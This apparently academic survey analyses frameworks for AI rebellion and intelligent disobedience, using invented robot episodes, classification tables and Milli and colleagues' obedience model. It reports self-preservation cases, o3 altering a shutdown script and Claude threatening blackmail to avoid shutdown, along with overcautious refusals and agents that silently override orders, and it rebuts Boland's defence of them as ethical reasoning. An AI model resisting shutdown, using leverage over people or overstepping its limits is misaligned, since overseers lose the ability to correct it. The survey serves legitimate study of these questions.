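In scenario 6, Cara refuses a task because it would put too much strain on her collaborators, who are neither the rebel nor the interactor. The framework's focus dimension has no category for concern about third parties, so her refusal is classed as inward-oriented, like that of a robot protecting itself from a fall. The dimension needs a third category, since Aha and Coman themselves expect such cases when they suggest that an agent could use a model of its teammates' emotions to decide whether to rebel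 on their behalf.

### Five settings from the literature

Mirsky and Stone list three scenarios from Coman and Aha's 2018 article, which involve a furniture-moving robot, a personal assistant and an observer of a hiring committee. In 2017, Coman, Johnson, Briggs and Aha used scenarios about military unmanned vehicles and computational creativity. A setting alone is not enough to classify a rebellion, so the list below adds an invented episode to each setting.

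- *Furniture-moving robot.* A person carrying a wardrobe with the robot tells it to raise its end. It replies that the wardrobe would hit a lamp, and keeps its end where it is. Its designers gave it a rule against damaging the customer's belongings.
- *Personal assistant.* A user tells the program to clear Friday's calendar. It deletes everything except a hospital appointment and doesn't mention the exception. Its designers gave it a general aim of protecting the user's health and did not foresee this.
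- *Hiring-committee observer.* The program interrupts a meeting to point out that the committee has asked only the women about childcare. Its designers built it to do this.
- *Military unmanned aircraft.* An operator orders the aircraft to descend for a sharper photograph. It replies that it will stay out of range of ground fire. Its designers gave it a rule to protect itself.
- *Songwriting program.* Four people and a program each add a verse to a song. The people's verses rhyme and the program's does not. Its designers rewarded surprising lines and did not expect it to drop the rhyme.

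| Episode | Expression | Focus | Initiation | Design | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture-moving robot | Explicit | Inward | Reactive | Intentional | Altruistic |
| Personal assistant | Implicit | Inward | Reactive | Unintentional | Altruistic |
| Hiring-committee observer | Explicit | Outward | Proactive | Intentional | Altruistic |
| Military aircraft | Explicit | Inward | Reactive | Intentional | Egoistic |
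| Songwriting program | Implicit | Inward | Proactive | Unintentional | Neither |

These categories describe individual episodes of rebellion, not the machines involved. If the furniture-moving robot had noticed the lamp first and told the person to stop pushing, its rebellion would have been proactive and outward-oriented. A company therefore can't allow some types of rebellion and forbid others by choosing which products to build.

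The songwriting program is the only one that doesn't fit. An unrhymed verse doesn't obviously serve the people's interests, and it doesn't help the program's charge, skills or survival. Cara's answer in the line experiment raises the same problem, because she aims to say what she believes is true. So does a game character that refuses an order because obeying would be out of character. "Altruistic" and "egoistic" cover motives that concern somebody's interests, but an agent can also act on a standard, such as accuracy or consistency, regardless of who benefits.

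The hiring-committee observer fits every category but may not be a rebel. If the company installed it to look for bias, it is doing its job when it interrupts. It can still be rebelling against the committee, just as an AI that refuses a request can be obeying its developer while disobeying the user. Anyone classifying the case therefore has to identify the interactor before assigning the other categories.

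### Whether the dimensions are independent

If an agent's category on one dimension always determined its category on another, the framework would need only one of the two. The three original dimensions pass this test, because each of their eight combinations has at least one possible case:

| | Inward-oriented | Outward-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, reactive | A Nao refuses an order to walk off a desk. | A technician proposes to skip a test, and a robot says "No." |
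| Explicit, proactive | A warehouse robot announces, before anyone asks, that it will take no more work today. | A patrol robot corrects its teammate. |
| Implicit, reactive | An assistant leaves one appointment in a calendar that it should have cleared. | A user asks whether a draft is ready to send, and a chatbot returns it with the errors corrected and no comment. |
| Implicit, proactive | Cara gives her own answer in the line experiment. | A companion robot looks disappointed when a child will not share. |

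Published systems are spread much less evenly across the categories. The Nao, the herbicide drone of Boggs and colleagues, and the gardening robot that refuses to undo its own goals are all explicit, inward-oriented and reactive. They differ only on the trigger dimension. The Nao reasons from a belief about harm, the drone makes a weighted random choice, and the gardening robot compares one goal with another.

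Boggs and colleagues also connect initiation with the stages of rebellion, leaving out pre-rebellion because their drones are "reactive, not proactive". But reactive rebels can apparently have a pre-rebellion stage too. Aha and Coman illustrate this stage with scenario 6, in which Cara observes her teammates over a long collaboration and then refuses a task. Her refusal is presumably reactive, yet it has the longest pre-rebellion in Aha and Coman's paper.

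Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not classify their agents along these dimensions, which makes the agents a useful test of the categories. The Adaptive drone makes a detour, the Nonadaptive drone stops, and the cowardly game character gives up on the gold. All three change only their own behaviour and none objects aloud, so in the same situation they fall into the same categories.

For the user, though, a detour is very different from an abandoned task. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also consider the difference important, and contrast their drones with earlier rebel agents that responded to such a discrepancy by generating a new goal. A classification could record the difference by how much of the order the agent still carries out. The agent may achieve the goal in another way, suspend it, drop it or work against it. This is independent of the existing dimensions, since an agent can do any of the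 four openly or secretly.

The drones are also hard to classify by initiation. If a red zone already lies across the route when a user picks a destination, the drone's detour is reactive because it responds to that order. If the zone appears ten moves later, the user has made no recent request, so the detour is proactive by the reasoning that made the load-carrying robot proactive. The program runs the same check and makes the same repair in both cases, so the category depends on when the weather changed and doesn't describe the agent.

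### Betrayal, revenge and justice in a prison

Amos-Binks and colleagues applied the 2017 framework to behaviour its authors had not considered. They work with story plans, in which every step a character takes must help achieve one of that character's goals. A *causal link* connects two steps when one produces a condition the other needs.

In the story of Smith and the prison warden, the two share a plan to clear Smith's name at a trial. The warden's approval of the trial and Smith's testimony are causally linked. The warden would rather retire rich on the embezzled money, so he denies the trial and breaks the link. Smith can find no other way to clear his name, so he drops that goal and adopts a new one.

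The paper defines three kinds of rebellion in these terms:

- *Betrayal.* Two characters have a shared plan for a goal. One of them then adopts a plan that breaks a causal link in the other's plan for it.
- *Revenge.* Someone's action has made a character reconsider a goal. The character adopts a plan that breaks a causal link in that person's plan.
- *Justice.* Someone's action has made a character reconsider a goal. The character adopts the goal that this person be brought to justice.

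The definition of revenge is too broad because it refers to a plan's effect and not its purpose. Suppose Smith gives up on the trial and escapes, and the warden's scheme collapses because nobody else can keep the books. Smith may only have wanted to be free, but his escape counts as revenge under this definition because it ended the scheme. Requiring the collapse to be Smith's goal would solve this.

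The same weakness makes it hard to separate justice from revenge. When Smith reports the warden to the tax authorities, the resulting conviction also prevents the warden from retiring rich. Smith's plan seems to fall outside the definition of revenge only because the authorities, not Smith, carry out the step that ruins the warden.

Amos-Binks and colleagues swap the names of the dimensions, apparently by mistake, when they classify the three behaviours. They attach "inward-oriented" to expression and "explicit" to focus, but they keep the categories' meanings, explaining "inward-oriented" as changing one's own behaviour and "explicit" as having an observable effect.

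Calling revenge explicit is no slip. The paper points out that Smith hides his accounting errors from the warden, but its reason for "explicit" is that the rebellion changes what Smith does and does not stay in his mind. Three separate questions show how little this establishes:

| | Does the rebel's behaviour change? | Does the rebel refuse or criticise anything to the interactor's face? | Does the interactor know at the time? |
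|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | Yes | Yes, the warden denies Smith's request | Yes |
| Revenge | Yes | No | No |
| Justice | Yes | No, Smith goes to the authorities | Not until they act |

Every rebellion that goes beyond a private thought gets a "yes" in the first column. If a "yes" there makes a rebellion explicit, the explicit category includes both a robot that says "I will not shred these files" and one that hides the files and reports that it shredded them. Under Aha and Coman's definition, Smith's revenge is implicit because he doesn't directly refuse or criticise anything.

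Amos-Binks and colleagues also doubt whether revenge belongs in the framework, since it may not support anything. But the definition of a rebel agent does not require a good purpose, so a better test is whether Smith rejects something the warden expects of him. If keeping the accounts is his job, he does, because his deliberate errors are then pretended compliance. If he instead ruined the scheme by setting fire to the warden's office, he would be attacking the warden's plan without rejecting any task of his own, and "sabotage" would be more accurate than "rebellion".

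### Whether two people would classify alike

None of these papers reports a test in which two people classified the same cases separately. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who classified their own agents. *The Ideal Rebellion* and the prison paper share two authors, Dustin Dannenhauer and David Aha, and Aha also co-wrote the framework that both papers apply. We would expect these researchers, more than others, to use its terms consistently. In both papers, "explicit" means visible, but the framework's 2017 definition is about direct refusal or criticism, so someone who read all three would have to choose between the two meanings.

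Focus would probably give more consistent results. All three papers define it the same way, and Boggs and colleagues apply it to their drones without difficulty.

A proper test would also have to allow for lucky agreement. Suppose two people classify 20 episodes as explicit or implicit and agree on 16 of them, or 80%. If each of them calls 16 episodes explicit and 4 implicit, they would be expected to agree on 68% even if they had assigned the labels at random:

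0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Two people who agree on 80% of cases have therefore achieved little more than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement matters here because most published rebels are explicit, and two people who wrote "explicit" every time would agree perfectly without understanding the term.

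Amos-Binks and colleagues propose an experiment that could be adapted to test the categories. Readers of the prison story would rate possible answers to questions about it on a four-point scale. For "Why did the warden deny Smith's trial?", the answer "Because the warden wanted to retire rich" should score well, and "Because he had a shared plan with Smith" should score badly. The paper lists twelve such pairs, six about betrayal and three each about revenge and justice, and leaves the experiment for future work.

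The pairs test whether readers understand the characters' reasons, not whether they can use the framework. But plain questions would also be a good way to find out why people classify an episode differently. If two people agree that Smith hid the errors but disagree on whether "explicit" applies, the definition is at fault. If they disagree about whether the warden could have noticed, the story needs more detail.

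### The five steps of intelligent disobedience

Mirsky and Stone divide intelligent disobedience into five steps, each of which is something the robot has to work out. Their paper mentions an intelligent cane that directs its user to another route when the chosen one is blocked. With some invented details, its reasoning could go like this:

1. *Global objectives.* The cane has a standing aim to get its user around safely and without wasted effort.
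2. *Local objectives.* The user wants to reach the pharmacy.
3. *Plan recognition.* From the direction she is walking in, the cane infers that she intends to go along Mill Street.
4. *Consistency check.* Mill Street is closed, so her plan will not get her to the pharmacy.
5. *Mediation.* The cane suggests the next street instead.

Mirsky and Stone map these five steps onto the four stages of rebellion. Pre-rebellion includes identifying both kinds of objective and recognising the plan. Deliberation also uses plan recognition, and adds planning and checking possible rebellious acts. Rebellion execution and post-rebellion overlap little with the steps. Mirsky later describes mediation as choosing whether to propose an alternative, ask a question or override the command. This is mostly deliberation, though a robot that proposes a new route has also begun to execute its rebellion.

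The steps are especially useful for finding out why a robot wrongly objected. Suppose the user is annoyed by the cane's suggestion and ignores it. She may have been on her way to meet the workers repairing Mill Street, in which case the cane got her local objective wrong. Or she may have meant to turn off before the closure, in which case the mistake was in plan recognition. If the street reopened yesterday, the consistency check used an old map. All three mistakes lead to the same suggestion, so classifying it by expression, focus and initiation would not help an engineer decide which part of the program to repair.

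The five steps leave out much that the broader framework covers. They assume that the robot serves a handler's aims, so they don't apply to a robot acting for itself or to an observer whose job is to protect applicants from a committee. They also end before the handler responds. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge this gap and add that a guide robot that changes the route should do so in a way its handler can understand and accept.

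### Is a refusal to cross the road proactive?

Mirsky and Stone also use the 2018 framework to describe intelligent disobedience, as a rebellion in which the robot acts altruistically and proactively, and which the robot's designers explicitly intended to make possible.

"Proactive" is the wrong category for the main example, in which a guide robot refuses its handler's command to go forward because a car is coming. The refusal is reactive because it responds to a command. The example of a semi-autonomous wheelchair on a congested road is also reactive, since the wheelchair should slow down even though its driver keeps pressing the accelerator. The cane comes closer to being proactive, since its user has chosen a route without asking it for anything.

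They may be using "proactive" in its everyday sense of thinking ahead. A guide robot has to predict what would happen if it obeyed, and in that sense every sensible refusal is proactive. But their abstract lists reacting to the environment, making proactive decisions and overriding commands separately, and intelligent disobedience is clearly a case of overriding commands.

The claim about design holds for the robots Mirsky and Stone want to build, but it does not follow from the definition of intelligent disobedience. The household robot that protects its owner's fast is intelligently disobedient even if its designers never imagined the refusal. Altruism is closer to being part of the definition, although it can overlap with self-interest, as when a robot takes a detour to refuel for its user's sake.

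### Levels of autonomy

Mirsky's 2025 scale sorts disobedience by how much an agent decides for itself. The examples come from the paper's table:

| Level | What the agent normally does | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | A factory arm repeats a fixed sequence of movements. | Apparent only: it stops because of a faulty motor. |
| L1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections. | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. |
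| L2: occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles. | It refuses an order to keep cleaning because a small animal is in its path. |
| L3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls a surgeon if anything unexpected happens. | It pauses stitching by a human operator when it detects unexpected bleeding. |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence, and supervisors can override it. | It takes a route through a restricted zone in an emergency. |
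| L5: full autonomy | A digital agronomist makes all the decisions on a farm. | It switches the farm to a crop outside its original mission. |

On this scale, what an agent can disobey changes with its autonomy. At L2 it can ignore an instruction, and at L3 it can also take control from a person for a while. An L4 agent already acts on its own, so it disobeys by breaking a constraint. An L5 agent has no instructions or constraints to break, so it can only disobey what Mirsky calls its "persistent mission", the objectives it exists to achieve. Classifying a rebellion as inward-oriented and explicit doesn't capture these differences.

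Some of the levels are less clear than the table suggests. In the text, an L1 agent lets the user decide whether to accept a correction, but the grammar checker in the table overrules a user who has already decided. The text also cites Electric Elves, a system of software assistants, as an early case of L1 disobedience. The assistants could reschedule meetings without explicit approval when their users were unavailable. That is more than support, and it is hard to say whom the system was disobeying, since its developers designed it to act for absent users.

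Mirsky defines disobedience at L5 as rejecting the agent's persistent mission as a whole, but also assumes that every agent above L0 adheres to its mission, which together rule out disobedience at L5. The agronomist doesn't quite match the definition either, because it is still running a farm.

The levels also describe acts better than they describe agents. Mirsky puts a guide dog at L2 when it refuses to step into the road and at L3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. A single dog may do both on one walk, so an owner could not tell from a label such as "an L2 robot" the highest level at which the robot might act.

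Language models are also hard to classify. Mirsky puts OpenAI's attempt to make ChatGPT less sycophantic at L2, arguing that the model then overrides users' implicit wish for agreeable answers. But a chatbot that only gives an opinion leaves the user free to ignore it, which seems closer to L1. The older dimensions are more informative here. If a user asks the chatbot for its opinion of a plan and it says the plan is bad, its rebellion is reactive and outward-oriented.

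They would also help with the grammar checker. A tool that imposes a correction and highlights it has the same level of autonomy as one that makes the change silently, but only the highlighted change is explicit. If the lawyer chose the "incorrect" term on purpose, the highlighting gives her a chance to restore it before anyone signs.

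## Rebellion as a design feature: the case and the objections

To ask how openly a grammar checker should overrule a lawyer is to assume that it should be able to overrule her at all. Aha and Coman think that many AI agents should have some ability of this kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people object, protest or refuse, they often serve good ends, such as safety, honesty or loyalty to colleagues.
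2. AI agents work in some of the same situations, for instance in teams with people.
3. In those situations, an agent may know something that its user does not, or may have to respect a constraint that the user has overlooked.
4. An agent that can only obey cannot act on that knowledge when it conflicts with an order.
5. Therefore designers should give some agents some capacity to refuse.

The seven invented Cara scenarios are the only evidence offered that protest serves good ends. People also refuse out of spite, laziness or confusion, and the scenarios don't show how often. Aha and Coman extend the case from people to machines mainly by appealing to teamwork. They argue that every member of a team of people and machines should uphold safety, ethics and solidarity, and should therefore resist actions that undermine them.

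An agent can sometimes use what it knows without refusing, by warning the person and then obeying. For example, a robot ordered to walk off a desk could report that there is no support ahead, wait for an answer, and walk if the person repeats the order. This robot is also a rebel in Aha and Coman's sense, because their term includes reluctance and protest. Their conclusion therefore has a weak version, that agents should be able to object, and a strong version, that some agents should be able to keep refusing after the person insists.

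Few people would dispute the weak version. The strong version depends on cases where a warning is not enough, such as when a car is coming and a blind handler has no time to listen, or when the person giving the order means to do harm. Those cases exist but are much rarer than cases where the agent knows something useful.

Aha and Coman also believe that rebellion is an unavoidable step in AI development, since autonomous agents already depart from their plans, adopt new goals and explore on their own initiative. But an agent can do all of this without opposing anyone, like the underwater vehicle that frees itself from a net. Greater autonomy does not make refusal inevitable, because designers could build an agent that improvises but gives way whenever a person objects.

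### The "positive no" and the robot uprising

Aha and Coman borrow the phrase "positive no" from William Ury, who divides such a refusal into three steps: preparing it, delivering it and following through. They map these steps roughly onto their own stages of rebellion.

Suppose a hospital manager tells a cleaning robot to mop a corridor during visiting hours. The robot prepares by checking who uses the corridor, and finds that it leads to the fracture clinic. It then tells the manager that its aim is to keep the corridor safe for patients on crutches, and offers to mop at nine. If she accepts, it follows through by turning up at nine.

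Because the robot says what it wants to protect, the manager can see what would change its answer, which a flat "no" would not have told her. She can close the corridor and send the patients round another way, and the robot will mop at once. But a positively worded refusal can still be wrong. A robot with an outdated floor plan would give the same polite answer about a corridor that patients no longer use.

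Aha and Coman also want to change the stories people tell about AI. They write that once the audience learns Cara is a machine, the popular version of her story defaults to a robot uprising. They would like to see AI rebels as protagonists.

A famous refusal by a fictional computer shows how hard it is to sort such stories into obedience and rebellion. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL 9000 refuses an astronaut's order and kills members of the crew. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) treats this as a story about the danger of obedience, because HAL follows the logic of its mission to the point of murder. Mirsky traces HAL's conduct to a conflict between keeping the mission secret and obeying the crew, in which HAL fails to put human safety first. Both readings fit the plot. HAL disobeys the crew because it is obeying the people who sent them, and greater obedience to the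 mission would not have made the crew safer.

The word "rebellion" probably works against Aha and Coman's aim. They concede in the abstract of their 2017 paper that science fiction has given AI rebellion "ample negative connotations". A person choosing an electric wheelchair, for example, would presumably rather read that it brakes before a kerb than that it can rebel. The word is still useful for research because it connects the subject to the psychology of human protest and covers agents that object to someone else's conduct. "Disobedience" doesn't fit those agents well, since there may be no order to disobey.

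Later writers who share the aim often choose other words. Mirsky (2025) argues for "intelligent disobedience" and maintains that a guide dog's refusal is not a sign of defiance. In *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, Boland (2025) defends disobedient AI systems more boldly than Aha and Coman do, but uses "AI rebellion" only for the alarmist reading that the article rejects. The Rebellion and Disobedience in AI workshops keep both terms, and Mirsky directs interested researchers to their website. "Rebellion" is a serviceable label for classifying behaviour, but "refusal" or "objection" would raise fewer fears when persuading the public that a machine should sometimes decline instructions.

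### When a robot does better by not obeying

Aha and Coman argue in words and by example. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue mathematically that a robot can serve its owner better by sometimes disobeying, and they show when this fails.

In their model, a person and a robot want the same thing, but only the person knows exactly what that is. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is a weighted sum of features φ, which might be the speed, cost and safety of the action:

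*R*(*s*, *a*) = θ₁φ₁(*s*, *a*) + … + θₖφₖ(*s*, *a*)

The weights θ are the person's preferences. The robot does not know them and has to infer them from the orders, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The person makes mistakes, and is more likely to give good orders than bad ones. In the simplified version that Milli and colleagues analyse, where one step does not affect the next, the probability of an order *o* is proportional to

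exp(*R*(*s*, *o*) / β)

When β is close to zero, the person nearly always gives the best order. When it is very large, the orders are almost random.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it does what the person ordered. Its "autonomy advantage" Δ is the average extra reward from its own choices compared with carrying out the orders:

Δ = E[*R*(*s*, robot's action) − *R*(*s*, *o*)]

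A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative on average for a robot that has a correct model and picks the best action in light of all the orders so far. Carrying out the order is always one of its options, so it departs from the order only when it expects to do better. They also prove that this robot will obey every order if, and only if, the person always gives the best one.

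For example, suppose a nurse sends a delivery robot off by pressing one of two buttons, "lab" or "ward". She always wants her trays to go to the lab, but the buttons are close together and she hits the wrong one 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for the right destination and 0 for the wrong one, this corresponds to a β of about 0.72. The robot starts with no idea which destination she prefers. After eight presses of "lab" and two of "ward", the odds that she prefers the lab are

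(0.8 / 0.2)⁸⁻² = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1

If she now presses "ward", the odds in favour of the lab fall only to 1,024 to 1, so the robot goes there anyway. An obedient robot would deliver 80% of her trays correctly, whereas this one soon delivers nearly all of them correctly. It then obeys only about 80% of her button presses, because it ignores the ones she makes by mistake.

Now suppose that her finger never slips. One tray in five contains medicine, which she wants on the ward, but the robot has no feature for what is on the tray. The robot sees the same pattern of presses as before and draws the same conclusion with the same confidence. This time it is the obedient robot that gets everything right:

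| Why the nurse presses "ward" | Obedient robot correct | Inferring robot correct, once it has learned | Advantage of inferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her finger slips | 80% | About 100% | +20 points |
| The tray contains medicine | 100% | About 80% | −20 points |

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. When the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than an obedient robot. They call this "rebellion regret". When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model and still did better than an obedient robot. Extra features give a robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it is less likely to treat the order as a mistake.

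A robot whose model has too few features may be unable to make sense of an order. In an everyday version of one of their examples, a robot controls a heater with three settings, and temperature is the only feature in its model. A positive weight on temperature makes "high" the best setting, and a negative weight makes "low" the best. No weight makes "medium" the single best choice, so the robot treats every request for "medium" as an error.

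Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether it could explain each one individually. If it could not explain enough of them, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. In their simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test would catch the heater's mistake but not the delivery robot's, because each press of "ward", taken alone, can be explained by the nurse preferring the ward.

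A robot that is optimal in theory can be less safe in practice than a simpler one. It averages over all the preferences the person might have, and its choices can go wrong if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. A simpler robot, which adopts the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, chooses the same actions whatever level of error it assumes. It also obeys the first order whenever some set of preferences could explain it. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

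This supports Aha and Coman's case only in part. The robot in the model never speaks, so its disobedience is a silent change of plan, the kind of rebellion that is hardest to justify. If the delivery robot asked "Did you mean the lab?", the nurse's answer would settle the matter in both versions. But the model also makes the case look weaker than it is, because the robot knows nothing about the world that the person does not. A robot that could see a flood in the ward would have a reason to disobey even a nurse who never pressed the wrong button.

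### Objections and replies

**Mistaken refusals.** A robot that is usually right about danger may still be wrong in most of its refusals, because most orders are harmless. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and the robot always refuses it but also refuses 1% of the harmless ones. It will refuse about 11 orders, 10 of them by mistake. Defenders can reply that a mistaken refusal often does little harm. Ten needless stops at a kerb are acceptable if the robot also avoids one car, provided that the handler can find out why it stopped and correct it. The same error rate would be intolerable in a machine that dispatches ambulances. The reply therefore depends on the job, and it fails when nobody can correct the robot in time.

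**Exploitation.** Mirsky warns that people could turn a system's capacity to disobey against it. Users already get around the safety rules of language models by presenting harmful requests as hypothetical or fictional. If a system may depart from its instructions for a good enough reason, users could also manipulate it by supplying that reason. Mirsky proposes a second layer of protection, "Level-2 guardrails", to stop people from subverting the disobedience mechanism, but the article does not say how these guardrails would work.

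How much an attacker can gain depends on what disobedience allows the agent to do. If the agent can only decline, an attacker can at most stop it working, though that can be serious, for instance if someone persuades the ambulance system that every call is a prank. Mirsky's warehouse robot is much more exposed because it is allowed to break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A thief could get the explosives outside the fence by lighting a convincing fire.

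**Loss of trust.** Mirsky cites research by Robinette and colleagues showing that trust in robots depends strongly on how consistently they seem to perform, especially when time is short. A refusal that contradicts a person's intuition may therefore damage trust even if it turns out to be right. Aha and Coman reply that a refusal can also increase trust.

Explanations help, but their timing matters. Mirsky reports that Vered and colleagues found that operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when the system gave them a fixed sequence of explanations. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask. A guide dog's handler doesn't need an explanation at the kerb because they learned beforehand that the dog stops for cars. A robot's users could similarly learn in training what to expect from it. The aim is for users' trust to match the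 robot's reliability, and a robot that would roll off a loading dock on command deserves less trust.

**Unclear responsibility.** Suppose Mirsky's surgical robot interrupts a surgeon's stitching because of bleeding that turns out to be harmless, and the interruption injures the patient. The surgeon can blame the robot for stopping the work, while the manufacturer can say that the surgeon was in charge. Mirsky cites Rachum-Twaig and Somech's argument that the law needs new norms of accountability for such agents, not just copies of the norms for people.

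An obedient robot can raise the same problem. If the robot had detected dangerous bleeding but done nothing because the surgeon had told it to wait, a court would still have to decide who was at fault. Boland objects to the view that machines fall outside moral assessment because they lack consciousness, arguing that their decisions have moral consequences and so people must evaluate them ethically. That seems right, but it doesn't give the injured patient anyone to sue. To settle that, the hospital and the manufacturer need to agree before the operation who is responsible for an interruption, and the robot needs to record why it interrupted.

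**Loss of human control.** An agent that can reject one order might reject all of them, including the order to stop. Most replies to the other objections would then fail, because they assume that people can correct an agent that refuses wrongly. Answering this objection requires limiting what the agent may refuse and settling who sets those limits.

### Mirsky's limits

Mirsky proposes three restrictions as a starting point for research on disobedient agents. The agent should have a persistent mission and fully share its human teammates' objectives, the limits of its autonomy should be clear, and human designers should keep ultimate control over what it does.

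Requiring shared objectives rules out much of what Aha and Coman wanted to include. A robot that refuses a task because it would learn nothing, or protests against its owners on behalf of a minority, does not fully share its teammates' aims. Mirsky suggests studying cooperative settings such as guide robots before harder ones such as law enforcement. Shared aims do not prevent mistakes, however. The delivery robot had the same goal as the nurse but still took her medicine to the lab.

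Clear boundaries are harder to draw than they sound. Mirsky's example is that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions, but Mirsky also warns in the same article that robots which avoid collisions too strictly become overcautious and even antisocial. The article includes examples of hospitals where nurses walk up to a robot to take medicines from it or patients lean in for a selfie. These passages are consistent only if somebody defines "collision" to exclude welcome contact. The warehouse robot that breaks through its fence is a more direct problem, because the fence is about as clear a boundary as a designer could draw. Mirsky also wants researchers to start in controlled environments where designers can fully understand how the agent deliberates, which would exclude most systems built on large language models.

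Mirsky gives ultimate control to the designers. A surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency, but its developers must control the thresholds for doing so, within the rules set by regulators. This does not give the surgeon a way to overrule the robot during an operation.

*R-HTN*, by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, credits Mirsky with a different set of requirements: a disobedient agent should be transparent (it explains why it disobeys), justifiable (its reasons rest on defensible principles) and controllable (the user can override it). The extended version of Mirsky's article also favours transparency, but its three limits are the ones above, and it gives control to the designers, not the user. The reference in *R-HTN* also lists two co-authors, whereas the publication record names Mirsky alone. The three requirements are sensible, but the attribution looks like a mistake, and crediting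 them to *R-HTN* would be safer.

If a wheelchair refuses to leave a building because it mistakes a ramp for a staircase, the person in it needs an immediate way to override it, because the designers' control over its refusal thresholds will help only with next year's model.

### Obedience as a measure of safety

Boland thinks AI companies put too much weight on control. In Boland's view, safety testers treat obedience as a proxy for ethical behaviour because it is easy to score and because companies would rather not say publicly when a model should disobey. Boland compares AI agents with doctors, soldiers and civil servants, whom we do not consider safe merely because they obey. Soldiers learn to recognise unlawful orders, and the Nuremberg tribunal held that following orders does not excuse someone who had a moral choice.

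Boland also points out that a rule against causing harm gives no guidance when every option harms someone. In medical triage, where staff sort patients by urgency because there is not enough care for everyone, treating one person makes another wait. Boland expects the public to accept ethical decisions by AI first in areas like triage and disaster response, where the benefits could be obvious.

The argument shows that obedience is not sufficient for good behaviour. Boland's reading of two safety tests from 2025 is much less convincing. In one, Palisade Research had OpenAI's model o3 solve basic maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 altered the shutdown script or the command so it could continue. In the other, Anthropic gave its model Claude an email account at a fictional company and told it to promote American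 industrial competitiveness. Claude read that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and it threatened to expose the affair.

Boland interprets both as early signs of ethical reasoning. But nothing ethical was at stake in the maths test, since nobody would have suffered if the remaining problems had gone unsolved. Claude did cite harm to American interests when weighing whether to accept the shutdown, which might be a reason to object but does not justify blackmail. The comparison with the professions counts against Boland, because a doctor may refuse to follow a hospital policy that hurts patients but would lose the right to practise for threatening to tell the director's wife about an affair.

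Boland complains that Anthropic's scenario was a caricature, with a vague mission and no clear benefit from keeping the model running. If so, the scenario is poor evidence of moral judgment as well as of danger.

Microsoft's position is nearly the opposite. On 14 September 2026, its AI division published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct", a 37-page document on keeping people in control that is to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft has invited comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The two provisions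 that matter most here require models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

The second of these provisions requires a model to leave some orders unfulfilled, although it sounds like a demand for obedience. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to publish a new version of a program by six o'clock. The agent lacks permission to publish, and while looking for a way to proceed, it finds a colleague's password in an old file. An agent that aimed only to complete its task would use the password and publish on time, but the draft requires the agent to miss the deadline, and to refuse if the user then tells it to use the password.

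The rule can do harm in emergencies. It would keep Mirsky's warehouse robot inside its fence while the fire spread towards the explosives. Microsoft could answer that people should plan for fires, for example by giving the night guard a switch that opens the gate. That answer works well for fires, which everyone expects, but less well for dangers that nobody planned for. In those situations, though, a robot's model of the world is also most likely to be missing something.

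### Refusing a task and resisting control

Boland and Microsoft seem to disagree about whether AI should obey, but that question combines two others. One is whether an agent may decline to do something. The other is whether it may stop people from correcting it, replacing it or switching it off. An agent can do either without the other:

| | Accepts correction and shutdown | Resists correction or shutdown |
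|---|---|---|
| Carries out its task | A drone photographs a field and lands when its operator recalls it. | o3 keeps solving maths problems and alters the shutdown script. |
| Refuses its task | A robot will not shred files that a court wants, but lets the manager switch it off. | A robot will not shred the files and disables its own off switch. |

The o3 case is the most instructive because, as Boland notes, the model was pursuing a goal the testers had given it. Training models never to turn down a task would not have prevented this, and might have made it more likely if it taught them that finishing the task matters above all. The robot that refuses to shred the files, on the other hand, leaves the manager in charge. She can switch it off and shred them herself, and she will have to answer to the court if she does.

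Aha and Coman's argument supports only refusal that leaves people in control. Cara does good as an engineer by withholding her work and saying why, without taking control from her supervisor. The argument for letting an agent refuse is also strongest when people can overrule a bad refusal, and an agent that resists shutdown removes that safeguard just when its judgment is in doubt. A robot whose model lacks an important feature can be very confident and wrong, as the delivery robot was at odds of 4,096 to 1. If it applied the same reasoning to a shutdown order, it might conclude that the nurse had pressed the off switch by mistake.

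So designers should not let the agent weigh a shutdown order against its other aims, but they still have to decide who may give one. Milli and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The car that ignores the child is not resisting control, because the child has no right to control it. A thief likewise has no right to turn off a security robot.

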